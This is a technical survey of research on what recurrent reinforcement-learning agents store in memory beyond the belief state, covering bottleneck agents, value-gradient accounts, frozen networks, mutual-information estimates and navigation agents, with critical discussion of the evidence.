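- **Changing slot machines.** Each machine switches at random between a better and a worse payout rate during an episode of 300 steps. In the simplest version the rates are 90% and 10%, and each machine has a 10% chance of switching at every step.
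- **Fixed Tiger.** One door hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. The agent can pay 1 to listen for the tiger, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, or 70% in a harder version.
- **Changing Tiger.** The tiger also has a 10% chance of switching doors at each step, so old information becomes less reliable.
- **Oracle bandit.** One of ten machines pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which machine pays 5. The agent has six steps.
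- **Hidden-goal cart.** The agent drives a cart along a track toward a goal at +1 or −1, which it must infer from noisy rewards.

The optimal agent's memory is small in all of these tasks. In the Tiger tasks, for example, it is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

The study compared two kinds of agent, both with a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units. The rest of the network chooses actions using only the bottleneck's output. In the standard agent, RL², the whole network learns from reward. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and bottleneck learn to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chooses actions learns from reward.

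The bottleneck of the predictive agent describes a probability distribution qₜ over a hidden quantity mₜ. At each step, training tries to increase

log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − 0.01 · KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

The first two terms favor accurate predictions of the next observation o and reward r after action a. The last term penalizes moving the distribution away from where it was one step earlier. This discourages the bottleneck from taking in details that do not improve prediction, but it does not encourage dropping a detail that was once useful, because dropping it would also change the distribution and incur the penalty.

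### What the predictive agent's memory holds

The best indicator of excess history here is the error in translating the optimal agent's state into the network's state. The table gives this error in hundredths for at least one version of each task class.

| Task | Bottleneck, standard | Bottleneck, predictive | Bottleneck, predictive without KL penalty | Recurrent layer, standard | Recurrent layer, predictive |
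|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slot machines | 5.38 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Changing slot machines, simplest version | 2.38 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 10.26 | 4.86 |
| Fixed Tiger, 80% accuracy | 8.04 | 2.92 | 4.10 | 24.95 | 28.31 |
| Changing Tiger, 80% accuracy | 6.27 | 1.78 | 2.90 | 29.50 | 14.39 |
| Changing Tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.10 | 2.30 | 7.37 | 35.44 | 20.65 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | 2.64 | 53.72 | 39.33 |
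| Hidden-goal cart | 30.51 | 13.16 | 3.22 | 36.02 | 32.78 |

The predictive agent's error in the bottleneck is lower in every row, by a factor of 2 to 22. On most of these tasks both agents earned close to the optimal reward, so the difference would not have shown in their scores.

The standard agent's larger error usually arose because its bottleneck varied in ways that the belief does not explain, not because the bottleneck lacked the belief. In the fixed Tiger task with 80% accuracy, the error in recovering the belief from the bottleneck was small for both agents, at 0.08 hundredths for the standard agent and 0.31 for the predictive one.

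In the oracle bandit, by contrast, the standard agent learned to consult the oracle machine first but did not use the answer consistently. Its error in recovering the belief was 6.45 hundredths, compared with 0.08 for the predictive agent. The standard agent's memory varied with things the belief leaves out but was also missing part of the belief, so storing a lot of history doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps the useful part.

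A narrow layer alone did not produce a compact memory, since both agents had bottlenecks of the same size. The predictive agent also did not need a tight bottleneck. Kuo and colleagues varied its width from 1 to 32 units in the oracle bandit. Performance suffered with only one or two units, but errors stayed low at larger widths, even when the layer had far more room than the belief required.

On the fixed slot machines, the predictive agent's bottleneck is close to the optimal state, but its recurrent layer has an error of 21.37, nearly twice the standard agent's. Its recurrent layer is also further from the belief than the standard agent's in the fixed Tiger task, though it is closer in the tasks where the hidden state changes. The predictive agent can therefore pass its policy a compact summary while keeping a much more detailed record one layer earlier. Information missing from the bottleneck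 cannot affect the current action, but it could reach the bottleneck later because the recurrent layer feeds into itself at the next step.

A claim that an agent has learned the belief state and nothing more might be roughly true of the layer that the policy reads but false of the agent's memory as a whole.

The size of the errors should also be read with caution, because mean squared error depends on the scale of the activations. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled their activations, but Kuo and colleagues don't mention doing so, so part of the difference in error between two layers could come from one having larger activations. This is more of a problem when comparing the bottleneck with the recurrent layer than when comparing the same layer in two agents, though the KL penalty could also affect the scale of the bottleneck.

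The excess history also seems to have had little effect on reward in some tasks. In the changing Tiger task with 80% accuracy, replacing the bottleneck's state with a translated optimal state, which averages out the excess history, changed the return by 0.0201 for the standard agent and 0.0199 for the predictive one. The effect was about the same even though the standard agent had more extra variation.

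### Is the KL penalty responsible?

The KL penalty may be what keeps the predictive agent's bottleneck compact, so Kuo and colleagues trained agents without it. On the fixed slot machines, the error rose only from 0.81 to 1.02, still far below the standard agent's 5.38. The error also rose in the Tiger tasks, but it fell by more than half on the simplest changing slot machines and from 13.16 to 3.22 in the cart task.

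The oracle bandit shows why the two directions are worth separating. Removing the penalty barely changed the error that indicates excess history, from 2.33 to 2.64, but the error in recovering the belief rose from 0.08 to 24.4. Without the penalty, the bottleneck lost information that the task required. Kuo and colleagues conclude that suitable regularization may promote compact, belief-like memories, which fits most of their results. The evidence that this penalty removes excess history is weaker.

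They also trained the recurrent layer and bottleneck on both reward and prediction. This brought no consistent improvement, and they attribute most of the predictive agent's advantage to learning to predict. Prediction generally requires more information than good performance does, but in these tasks the belief is the information the network needs for prediction. Training on prediction therefore teaches the bottleneck to represent the whole belief, whereas reward provides little signal about how to represent anything that does not change the action.

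### Does a more compact memory transfer better?

Kuo and colleagues suggest that a memory closer to the belief also helps an agent generalize. They trained both agents on the changing Tiger task with 70% accuracy, then tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, close to optimal, while the standard agent's was −25.56.

This doesn't show that excess history caused the standard agent's lower return. The standard agent was already worse on the training task, where only the predictive agent came close to the optimum. The two agents also had different learning objectives, and reward trained different parts of their networks. Any of these differences could affect transfer even if both memories held the same amount of history.

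A perfect copy of the training belief would not have been ideal for the test either. Starting from even odds, a single sound should raise the probability of one door to 0.7 in the training task but to 0.8 in the test. An agent that applied the correct training update in the test would underestimate how much it had learned from the sound, and might listen too often.

In a second experiment, the agents trained first on oracle bandits where the best machine was one of the first five, then on ones where it was one of the other five. The predictive agent learned the new version faster. This comparison has the same problem, since the agents differed in much more than excess history.

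Researchers could isolate the effect of excess history on transfer by training many agents with the same objective, selecting those with equal returns on the original task, and testing whether the agents that encode more excess history transfer worse. They could also erase the excess history from a standard agent and test whether it transfers better.

### Why finding the belief is not enough

Several other studies have found the belief state in recurrent networks. *Echo of Bayes* (2025) studied two environments in which the experimenters knew the true state but the agent did not. Probes on the trained networks' hidden states reconstructed belief distributions close to the correct ones. This is good evidence that the networks kept the information needed to compute the belief.

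However, it cannot show that they kept nothing else. In the fixed Tiger task with 80% accuracy, suppose a network simply stores every sound it has heard, as +1 for left and −1 for right. Each sound multiplies the odds by 4 in one direction or the other, so the belief is given by

log(odds that the tiger is on the left) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) · log 4

where xᵢ is the i-th sound. A linear probe can add the stored sounds and multiply by log 4, and it will recover the log-odds perfectly. The network has done no Bayesian inference at all, and its memory includes the order of every sound. Restricting the probe to linear functions therefore doesn't solve the problem. A successful reconstruction sets a minimum on what the memory contains, but no maximum.

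Behavioral comparisons reveal even less about what agents store. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, compared a standard recurrent agent with one whose memory they erased after every episode. To make up for the erasure, they told the second agent which task it was in from the second episode onward. In one task, each episode was a single pull on one of two slot machines, only one of which paid out. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. They also behaved alike in a corridor where they had to find a goal at one end and then return to it.

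Alver and Precup conclude that the standard agent's memory acts as a belief about which task it is in. Their experiment shows that knowing the task was enough to reproduce the standard agent's behavior. But that agent would have scored the same if it had also remembered which machine it tried first, or how long it had spent searching the corridor.

Whether a network learns the belief state at all can depend on its size. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023) trained recurrent networks only to estimate value, not beliefs. Their memories came to encode information about the belief, but only when the networks had enough capacity. A network may therefore need some of its seemingly spare capacity to learn the belief, rather than to store excess history.

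### Memory as a value gradient

All these comparisons treat the belief as the standard for what an agent should remember. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the hidden state can carry less than the belief in continuous control problems, such as moving a robot's joints. They say it needs only the gradient of the value function, which is how much the expected future cost would change if the current state changed slightly.

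The reasoning starts from how an action affects the future. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost that the agent can achieve from x onward, and let λ be the gradient of V at x. Action u then changes the future cost at the rate λᵀg(x)u, and it also has an immediate cost c(u). The best action minimizes the sum:

c(u) + λᵀg(x)u

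For a single action with cost ½u² and g(x) = 1, the optimal action is u = −λ, where λ is the rate at which future cost rises as the state increases. Control theorists call λ the co-state. If raising the state by one unit would add 0.6 to the future cost, the agent should push with a force of −0.6. It needs no other information about the state to choose that action.

Leeftink and colleagues proved that a certain class of recurrent networks can carry λ exactly, up to a fixed linear transformation. These networks compute the new hidden state by multiplying the old one by a matrix and adding a vector, neither of which depends on the old hidden state. The proof assumes the agent can observe the full state.

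For partial observability, Leeftink and colleagues have an exact result only for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In that case, the hidden state is h = Px̂, where x̂ is the best estimate of the state and P is a fixed matrix. If P is invertible, x̂ can be recovered from h, so the memory contains the same information as the estimate in different coordinates. The value-gradient account therefore does not always imply a smaller memory. Leeftink and colleagues describe the belief and value-gradient readings as "nested rather than opposed".

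### Testing the value-gradient account

Their main test used a simulated oscillator with two variables. The agent observed only one of them but had to bring both to zero within 500 steps. The researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories and the value gradient at every point along them. They then trained agents with six kinds of recurrent unit, using ten random seeds for each, and fitted linear probes to predict the correct gradient from the hidden states.

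The gradient depends on the state, so a network that tracked only the state would partly pass this test. Leeftink and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe to predict the gradient from the true state, and it explained 87.0% of the variation. They counted a hidden state as representing the gradient, rather than only the state, if it beat this baseline. They recalculated the baseline for the states each agent visited.

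When agents learned from reward alone, only networks with S6 units clearly beat the baseline. The probe explained 90.9% of the variation for S6, 87.0% for the GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and 72.7% for the LSTM. So reward did not generally lead the networks to represent the gradient as the theory describes.

The researchers then added a training objective that pushed the hidden state to encode the gradient estimated by the part of the agent that predicts value. The GRU rose to 95.0% and the LSTM to 93.2%, although the proof covers neither type of network. Five of the six kinds of unit now clearly beat the baseline. The extra objective also increased returns on a simulated running task without velocity readings and on two simulated humanoid robots.

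These results are better evidence about the form of the information than about its amount. For this task, the state and the time remaining determine the optimal gradient. A hidden state that beats the linear baseline therefore encodes part of the nonlinear mapping from state to gradient, but this need not involve any more information about the past. The networks also did not discard the state, since linear probes explained between 81% and 96% of its variation after training on reward alone, and the figure rose for five of the six units with the extra objective.

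The extra objective also doesn't discourage excess history. It requires that a linear map can recover the gradient from the hidden state, but it doesn't limit what else the hidden state contains. The networks had 64 units, while the state and the gradient each consist of two numbers, so the hidden state had room for other information.

If the value-gradient account is right, a task may not require every part of the belief state. Suppose a robot has to walk at a steady speed across endless flat ground. The full belief state includes how far it has walked, but that distance doesn't affect future reward or the best action. The robot can therefore forget the distance, but an agent must still remember anything that later value gradients depend on, such as the cue in the T-maze.

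The account doesn't apply directly to the Tiger or coin tasks, where the hidden state is not something that the agent's actions push continuously. Where it does apply, it cannot make the excess smaller. Let b be the belief and λ the gradient estimate computed from it. Processing the belief cannot add information, so I(λ; M) ≤ I(b; M), and therefore

I(H; M) − I(λ; M) ≥ I(H; M) − I(b; M)

The left side is the excess history in memory M measured against the gradient, and the right side is the excess measured against the belief. Any history that a network stores beyond the belief is excess by both standards.

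## Does training remove the history that a task does not need?

A recurrent network can hold a detailed record of the past before any training, so finding excess history in a trained agent does not show whether training created it, left it unchanged or removed part of it.

### The reservoir effect

The simplest recurrent network is linear. At each step it multiplies its hidden state by a fixed matrix A, then adds the new observation o multiplied by another fixed matrix B. If it starts from zero, its hidden state after step t is

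hₜ = Σₖ Aᵗ⁻ᵏ B oₖ, where k runs from 0 to t

Every past observation appears in this sum. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with A = 0.1 and B = 1. After the observations 3, 1 and 4, the hidden state is 4 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 4.13. The digits of 4.13 are the observations in reverse order, and the network stores them without any training or reward.

Random matrices mix the observations together, but a probe can usually still separate them. If each observation is one number and the hidden state has N units, then for almost any random A and B, a linear probe can exactly recover all N observations after N steps. In practice, how quickly each observation's trace in the hidden state fades limits what a probe can recover. When A is diagonal, each unit multiplies its old value by some number λ at every step. After 50 steps, 0.5% of an observation's original trace is left if λ = 0.9, and 61% if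 λ = 0.99.

Reservoir computing exploits this effect. Its practitioners leave a random recurrent network unchanged and train only a readout, which turns the hidden state into an output. They usually want the network to have the echo state property, which means that its hidden state eventually stops depending on where it started. To see when a linear network has this property, run two copies on the same observations from starting states that differ by d. The observations cancel, and after t steps the copies differ by

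Aᵗ d

This shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of A has a size below 1.

Even after the effect of the starting state has faded, a network's hidden state still reflects recent observations. If two histories differ only in the observation at step k, the resulting hidden states differ by Aᵗ⁻ᵏ B(oₖ − o′ₖ). This difference also fades, but it depends on the time since that observation, not on the time since the episode began.

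A recurrent network can also gradually lose all information about its observations while keeping information about its starting state indefinitely. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, construct a GRU with two units that does this. One unit keeps a running average of the observations, with weights that halve at each step into the past. The other is unaffected by the observations and stays at either 0 or about 0.96, depending on where it started. If the starting state was left over from an earlier episode, the second unit carries history from that episode indefinitely.

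### Agents with untrained memories

Wang and colleagues then tested how well agents perform when their recurrent units are frozen at their random initial weights. They compared trained and frozen versions of the GRU and of the LRU (linear recurrent unit), which follows the linear rule above with a diagonal A. Freezing left 47% to 70% of an agent's parameters untrained. Training still adjusted the layer that feeds observations into the memory, the small "mixer" layer after each recurrent unit, and the layers that compute actions or values.

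MemoryChain was the purest memory test. The agent sees one bit, then a run of zeros, and must report the bit at the end. The frozen LRU succeeded on all five seeds at delays of up to 256 steps, and the trained LRU did so at up to 512. The trained and frozen GRUs both did so at up to 128.

The other benchmarks were closer to ordinary tasks. POPGym's tasks include balancing a pole without seeing its velocity and repeating an observation from several steps earlier. The robot tasks hide either all positions or all velocities, and the pixel games show the agent only part of the board. The table gives average returns.

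| Benchmark | Settings | Seeds | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym | 18 | 10 | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Simulated robots | 7 | 10 | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Pixel games | 4 | 5 | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

An agent with no memory averaged about −0.01 on POPGym, so the frozen networks contributed a lot. On the pixel games, most of the frozen LRU's advantage comes from BattleShip, where the trained LRU's results varied widely between seeds. The frozen networks also started with a learning rate six times as high, so the pixel-game results do not establish that freezing improves the LRU.

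Freezing caused some large losses that don't show in the averages, mostly for the GRU. On the hardest version of pole balancing, freezing reduced the GRU's return from 1.00 to 0.70. Its return fell from 900 to 680 in a running task without velocity readings, and from 970 to 677 in a task where a robot swings a ball into a cup without position readings. The spread across seeds on the last task is what we would expect if three of the ten frozen networks had failed completely and the other seven had done as well as the trained ones. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting and at accumulating evidence.

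Training could still affect what the frozen agents stored in memory. The input layer could learn to filter out an observation before it reached the first recurrent unit. Most of the agents stacked two recurrent units, so the mixer between them could influence what the second one stored. Training the mixers raised the frozen LRU's POPGym return from 0.392 to 0.464 and the frozen GRU's from 0.341 to 0.386.

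Even so, the MemoryChain result shows why a successful probe needs to be compared with the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. A recurrent unit with random weights preserves the bit the agent will need only because it preserves its inputs in general, so it would also preserve a bit that never mattered.

In this comparison, the untrained copy should process the trained agent's observations and actions, because if it chose its own actions, it would go to different places and have a different past to remember. It should also have the weights the trained network had before training, because two random networks can have very different memories, as in the examples with λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99.

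### What happens to irrelevant variables during training

The best evidence that ordinary training discards information comes from Lambrechts and colleagues. They took two tasks, added variables that had no effect on reward, and tracked how the contents of the agents' memories changed during training. The tasks were the T-maze with a corridor of length 50 and Mountain Hike, in which an agent climbs toward a summit using only noisy readings of its altitude.

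Each irrelevant variable follows a random walk with steps of variance 1, and at every step the agent receives a reading of it with noise of the same variance. The researchers added one or four such variables to the T-maze. They trained agents to estimate the Q-function with five kinds of recurrent unit, four times each, and estimated how much the hidden states revealed about the beliefs over the relevant variables and, separately, over the irrelevant ones.

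In both tasks, the GRU's hidden state gained information about the relevant variables during training and lost information about the irrelevant ones. In the T-maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the optimal policy. But with four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still contained more irrelevant than relevant information at the end of training.

The other units mostly followed the same pattern. The exception was the bistable recurrent cell (BRC), a unit designed for long-lasting memory. In the T-maze, the information it held about irrelevant variables did not fall, even when there was only one such variable. With four, its return never came close to optimal. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the BRC's failure to filter out irrelevant information might explain its poor performance. But the poor performance could also explain the failure to filter, since a network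 that hasn't learned the task has little basis for filtering.

### How far to trust the estimates

The researchers measured mutual information with an estimator called MINE (mutual information neural estimator). It trains a separate network T to give high scores to genuine pairs of a hidden state and a belief from the same moment, and low scores to pairs that have been shuffled. For a hidden state M and a belief b, any such scoring function gives a lower bound:

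I(M; b) ≥ E[T(M, b)] over genuine pairs − log E[exp T(M, b)] over shuffled pairs

If the hidden state contains no information about the belief, T cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, and the bound is at most 0. The bound rises as T gets better at distinguishing them, so training T raises the bound toward the true value.

The estimator did well where the researchers could check it. In the plain T-maze, the estimates reached about 6.5 of the belief's 6.67 bits for a corridor of length 50, and about 7.0 of 7.66 bits for length 100. The irrelevant variables allow no such check because they are continuous. A falling estimate for them might mean that the information is gone, or only that it is too weakly or intricately encoded for T to detect. In a noiseless network, tiny differences between hidden states could still preserve much of it.

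The estimates also depend on the agent's behavior, because the researchers sampled histories using the agent's policy at that point in training. In this T-maze, a wandering agent can take up to the 150-step limit, while an optimal agent finishes in 51 steps. A random walk drifts further in a longer episode, so its position carries more information. Some of the early fall in irrelevant information could therefore come from shorter episodes, without any change in how the network filters its inputs.

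But this cannot explain the later fall in the estimate. Once the agent is optimal, it takes the same 51 steps every time, and the distribution of irrelevant readings stays the same for the rest of training. Any further fall must therefore come from a change in the network, which makes the fall after the agent becomes optimal the strongest part of the evidence.

Lambrechts and colleagues checked this more directly for the relevant variables by testing the GRU on histories from noisier policies, including a completely random one. The information about the belief still rose during training, so the rise is not just a side effect of the agent visiting different places.

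There is a further limit to what the experiment can show about memory. The best estimate of one of these random walks soon settles into a simple rule:

new estimate ≈ 0.38 × old estimate + 0.62 × latest reading

The last three readings supply 94% of the estimate. A network that reveals less about this belief has learned to ignore irrelevant recent inputs. This measure barely tests whether the network would also drop an irrelevant event from 50 steps earlier.

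The same calculation makes the result with four irrelevant variables less surprising. Halfway along the corridor, the latest reading alone gives about 3 bits of information on the belief for each irrelevant variable, or about 12 bits in total. That is nearly twice the most information the hidden state could hold about the relevant belief. The hidden state could therefore contain more irrelevant than relevant information without keeping a long record of the past.

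### Stable loops

Other evidence concerns what happens to small differences between hidden states. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues trained agents to play several episodes in the same maze or video-game level. After reaching the goal, an agent returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned to take a shorter route next time. The study covered simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the newer Mamba architecture, and used two very different training methods.

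Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state went around a closed loop each episode, typically returning to within about 0.00001 of where it had been an episode earlier. It cannot contain a usable count of completed episodes, because it is practically the same after the tenth as after the eleventh. The agent's memory has merged histories of different lengths that require the same behavior.

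The loops are also stable. Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that started almost identically and measured how fast they moved apart or together over 1,000 steps. The trained agents' simulations converged, while those of randomly initialized networks diverged. This measure covers the agent and its environment together, so it doesn't isolate the memory's stability. When they disturbed only the hidden state, it usually returned to its loop too. Returning took much longer in two games with moving enemies or fish, where the agent's observations don't repeat neatly.

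This suggests that training can make a network forget small differences between pasts. A random network that amplifies these differences would keep traces of a detour, although perhaps in a form that no simple probe could read. However, some random networks also forget small differences. The frozen LRU does so by construction, because all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. The contrast that Li and colleagues found therefore applies to their random networks, not to untrained networks in general.

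Large differences between hidden states can survive even in the trained networks. To map the possible loops, Li and colleagues started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly replayed the observations from one episode. The hidden states settled into a vast number of different loops, even though the observations were the same for every starting state.

Most of these loops produced the wrong actions, so they could not have continued in a real episode. The loops that produced the right actions fell into several separate clusters. So the network can apparently receive the same observations and produce the same actions while its hidden state still depends on where it started. That would be excess history if ordinary experience could put the agent on more than one of these loops. The experiment does not show that it can, because the starting states were random and the agent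 may never reach most of them.

The loops do contain useful information about the route. When the researchers gave an agent the hidden state of one that had already learned a maze, it settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. This happened even when they kept only the directions in the hidden state that best matched the agent's route and randomized the rest. The randomized directions were therefore unnecessary for this task, but the researchers did not test whether they held any information about the past.

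### An objective designed to discard

Freed and colleagues designed a training method called VIBES to produce a compact memory, which none of the methods discussed so far was designed to do. It is for agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Many such agents, including the widely used Dreamer family, train their memory to reconstruct the images they see. This rewards storing anything that helps reconstruct the images, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

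VIBES drops the reconstruction. Let sₜ be the agent's summary of its history at step t, aₜ its action and rₜ the reward. Training tries to increase

Σₜ [log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | everything before step t) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first two terms compare two predictions of the next summary. One predictor, p, uses only the previous summary and action. The other, q, also uses all earlier observations and actions. If q is as good as possible, the difference between the terms is at most 0 on average, and it reaches 0 only when the previous summary is as useful for this prediction as the full history. A summary that never changed would also make the difference 0, but it would fail the last term, which requires the summary to predict reward.

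Because this objective doesn't penalize surplus history, Freed and colleagues also limit the summary's precision. The summary is a vector of 50 numbers. The network rescales it to length 1, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Any detail that changes the summary by much less than the noise is effectively lost.

This is a loose limit. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the summary can carry at most

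(50/2) · log₂(1 + (1/50)/0.01²) ≈ 191 bits

at each step. Identifying one of 88 background scenes, as in one of the paper's tests, takes only 6.5 bits. The noise therefore doesn't force the agent to drop the scene. It gives the agent a reason to spend its limited precision on more useful things, and only an experiment can show how far it does so.

The main experiment used six simulated control tasks with background videos, shifting colors and a moving camera. The researchers tested the agents with background videos that had not appeared in training. VIBES had an average return of 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method and 277 for DreamerV3. Removing q from the objective lowered the average to 606. Training the same architecture to reconstruct images instead lowered it to 417, although that version did better on one of the six tasks.

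Higher returns show that the agent copes with distractions, but its summary may still include them. To check, Freed and colleagues looked at two robot-arm tasks set in front of photographs of real rooms. They took the agent's summary of each frame, found the five most similar summaries from other episodes, and counted how often the background was the same. If the summaries were unrelated to the background, the backgrounds would match about 1.1% of the time.

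| Task | VIBES | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Turning a faucet | 5.6% | 41.0% |

VIBES had discarded much more of the background than DreamerV3, but its figures were still five to seven times chance. The two agents' returns on these tasks did not differ significantly, although DreamerV3 had about three times as many learned parameters. So an agent with enough capacity could perform well while organizing its memory largely around an irrelevant background.

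On a simpler task, where an arm with two joints reaches for a target, VIBES discarded more than the background. It gave similar summaries to scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together. The best joint movements are the same in these scenes, so the task doesn't require the absolute angle, even though the simulator includes it in its description of the state.

These results have the same limitation as the random-walk experiment. The room stays in view throughout the episode, so ignoring it shows what the agent takes in, not necessarily what it later forgets. The policy also reads a second memory, which is built from past summaries and actions without added noise and so could retain an old action for longer than the noisy summary does.

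### Why the pressure is weak

Training seems to push irrelevant information out of memory, but not very hard. A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose the memory stores an irrelevant number z with strength a, and the agent's value estimate picks it up with weight w. The estimate then contains an error of w·a·z, which adds

w² a² · Var(z)

to the training loss. Training can remove this error by reducing a, which erases z from the memory, or by reducing w, which teaches the rest of the network to ignore it. Once either reaches 0, the loss gives no reason to change the other.

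With small steps, gradient descent reduces both a and w but keeps a² − w² constant. If a starts at 1 and w at 0.5, then w falls to 0 and a falls only to √0.75, or about 0.87. The irrelevant number then no longer affects the value estimate, but the memory still holds it at 87% of its original strength. If the starting values are swapped, training erases the number from memory. How much excess history survives can therefore depend on the network's initial weights.

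Real networks are far more complicated, but the model fits several of these findings. Freezing the recurrent weights mostly prevents the agent from changing a, and the frozen agents did well on most tasks by learning what to read from their memories. An agent can choose the best actions before its value estimates are accurate, so the amount of irrelevant information can keep falling after the policy is optimal, as it did in the T-maze. The model also fits the finding that the networks Mikulik and colleagues trained behaved almost optimally with memories that were probably not minimal.

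The model also explains why noise or a limit on capacity can help. An irrelevant signal that the readout ignores does no harm without either of these, but with one of them it can leave less precision for useful signals. There is then a reason to reduce *a* even after *w* has reached 0, unless the memory has plenty of room for both useful and irrelevant signals. The KL penalty that Kuo and colleagues used had mixed effects, so adding a restriction does not guarantee that training will remove the excess history.

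A more direct test would use a brief, irrelevant event, such as a lamp that shines red or blue at the start of the T-maze and then turns off. Researchers could train separate probes to read the lamp's color and the cue from the hidden state at every later step, both in the trained network and in an untrained copy that processes the same episodes. If training removes unneeded history, the trained network should lose the color sooner than the untrained copy, while keeping the cue at least as long. If it keeps both for longer, training has improved its memory without making it more selective.

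## What do navigating agents remember about the path they took?

Like the lamp in the T-maze, a detour in a maze happens once and then usually stops mattering, so navigation is a good setting for measuring excess history. Researchers know where the agent was at every step, so they can train a probe to read an old position from the agent's current internal state.

Successfully probing an agent for its past path doesn't necessarily show that it remembers more than its task requires, because the path can also reveal useful facts about the environment. An agent that has walked down a corridor has learned that the corridor is open, which may be useful later, although the order in which it explored two corridors usually isn't useful.

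### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to cross simulated replicas of real houses. At each step, an agent can move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its inputs include the coordinates of its goal, its position and heading relative to the start, and its previous action. They include nothing about walls, so it can detect a wall only by walking into it and moving less than expected.

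The agents had LSTM memories and learned from rewards for approaching and reaching the goal. In new houses, they succeeded 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. Their routes scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% would mean taking the shortest path every time.

The agent needs memory to keep track of the obstacles it has found, such as openings that lead nowhere, but not its own position, which the input supplies. The task doesn't require it to remember the order or timing of its visits, and it can forget a dead end once no sensible route to the goal leads past it.

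Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the useful memories go by running the trained network on only its last k observations, starting from a blank hidden state. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 meters on average. Old information clearly matters, but a single useful fact from 900 steps ago would be enough to produce this result. The network was also never trained with truncated memory. Agents trained with a limited window did better than agents whose memory was cut after training, but even with a window of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could train, they did worse than agents with unlimited memory.

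In a memory transplant experiment, one agent reached a goal, and a second agent then started from the same starting point with the first agent's final hidden state and tried to reach the same goal. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, about 13 points higher than when agents started with an empty memory. Memory from an untrained network that was moved along the same path was no better than an empty memory, so the reservoir effect can't explain the benefit. The transplanted memory worked equally well for the return journey, and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

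A separate network could also draw a floor plan from the final hidden state. The overlap between the predicted and true floor plans averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. The results were mixed for agents with a depth camera, which can see the walls and so have less need to remember them. The untrained memory did slightly better on overlap, while the trained memory did better on another measure of accuracy.

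### Do the agents forget their detours?

Wijmans and colleagues trained another set of decoders to recover the agent's position up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 meter, compared with 3.2 meters for decoders given a hidden state from a different trajectory.

This comparison gives the real hidden state an advantage that has little to do with remembering the path, because that state contains the agent's current position relative to the start. If an agent has walked straight for 40 steps and is now 10 meters east of the start, a decoder can infer from the current position alone that the agent was 5 meters east 20 steps ago. A hidden state from another trajectory contains the wrong current position, so the decoder can't infer this from it. As in conditional probing, the fairer baseline is a decoder that receives the agent's current input.

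The study's most interesting claim about excess history is that the agents forget detours. The researchers labeled the detours in 216 episodes by hand, counting any stretch of path that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the episodes had at least one, and the average detour lasted 101 steps. The decoders made systematic errors when reconstructing these stretches. If the agents discarded the detours but kept the rest of the path, their memories would be selective in just the way the task allows.

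But the geometry of a detour could produce the same errors. An agent that enters a side room and comes out again is back where it was, so its current position contains no information about the room. A decoder that only fitted a smooth path from the start to the current position would also get loops wrong, even if the network stored none of the path. An untrained copy of the network and the current-input baseline would be useful controls here too.

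The transplants don't settle this either. The second agents skipped many of the first agents' detours, and Wijmans and colleagues suggest they could do so partly because the memory no longer contained them. However, an agent that remembered the side room as a dead end would skip it too. Forgetting the room completely could even be harmful, because the agent might go in again, though it can safely forget how it moved around inside.

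### Foraging for thousands of steps

The blind agents lived for at most 2,000 steps and had a single goal. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with sight in ForageWorld, a longer and less predictable task. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Food is patchy and runs out where the agent eats it, so the agent has to leave a patch and come back later. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but the agent usually dies sooner.

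The reward at each step is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The agent earns 0.5 while all four levels are above 5, and 0.2 less for each level below 5. The formula includes no reward for remembering or planning a route.

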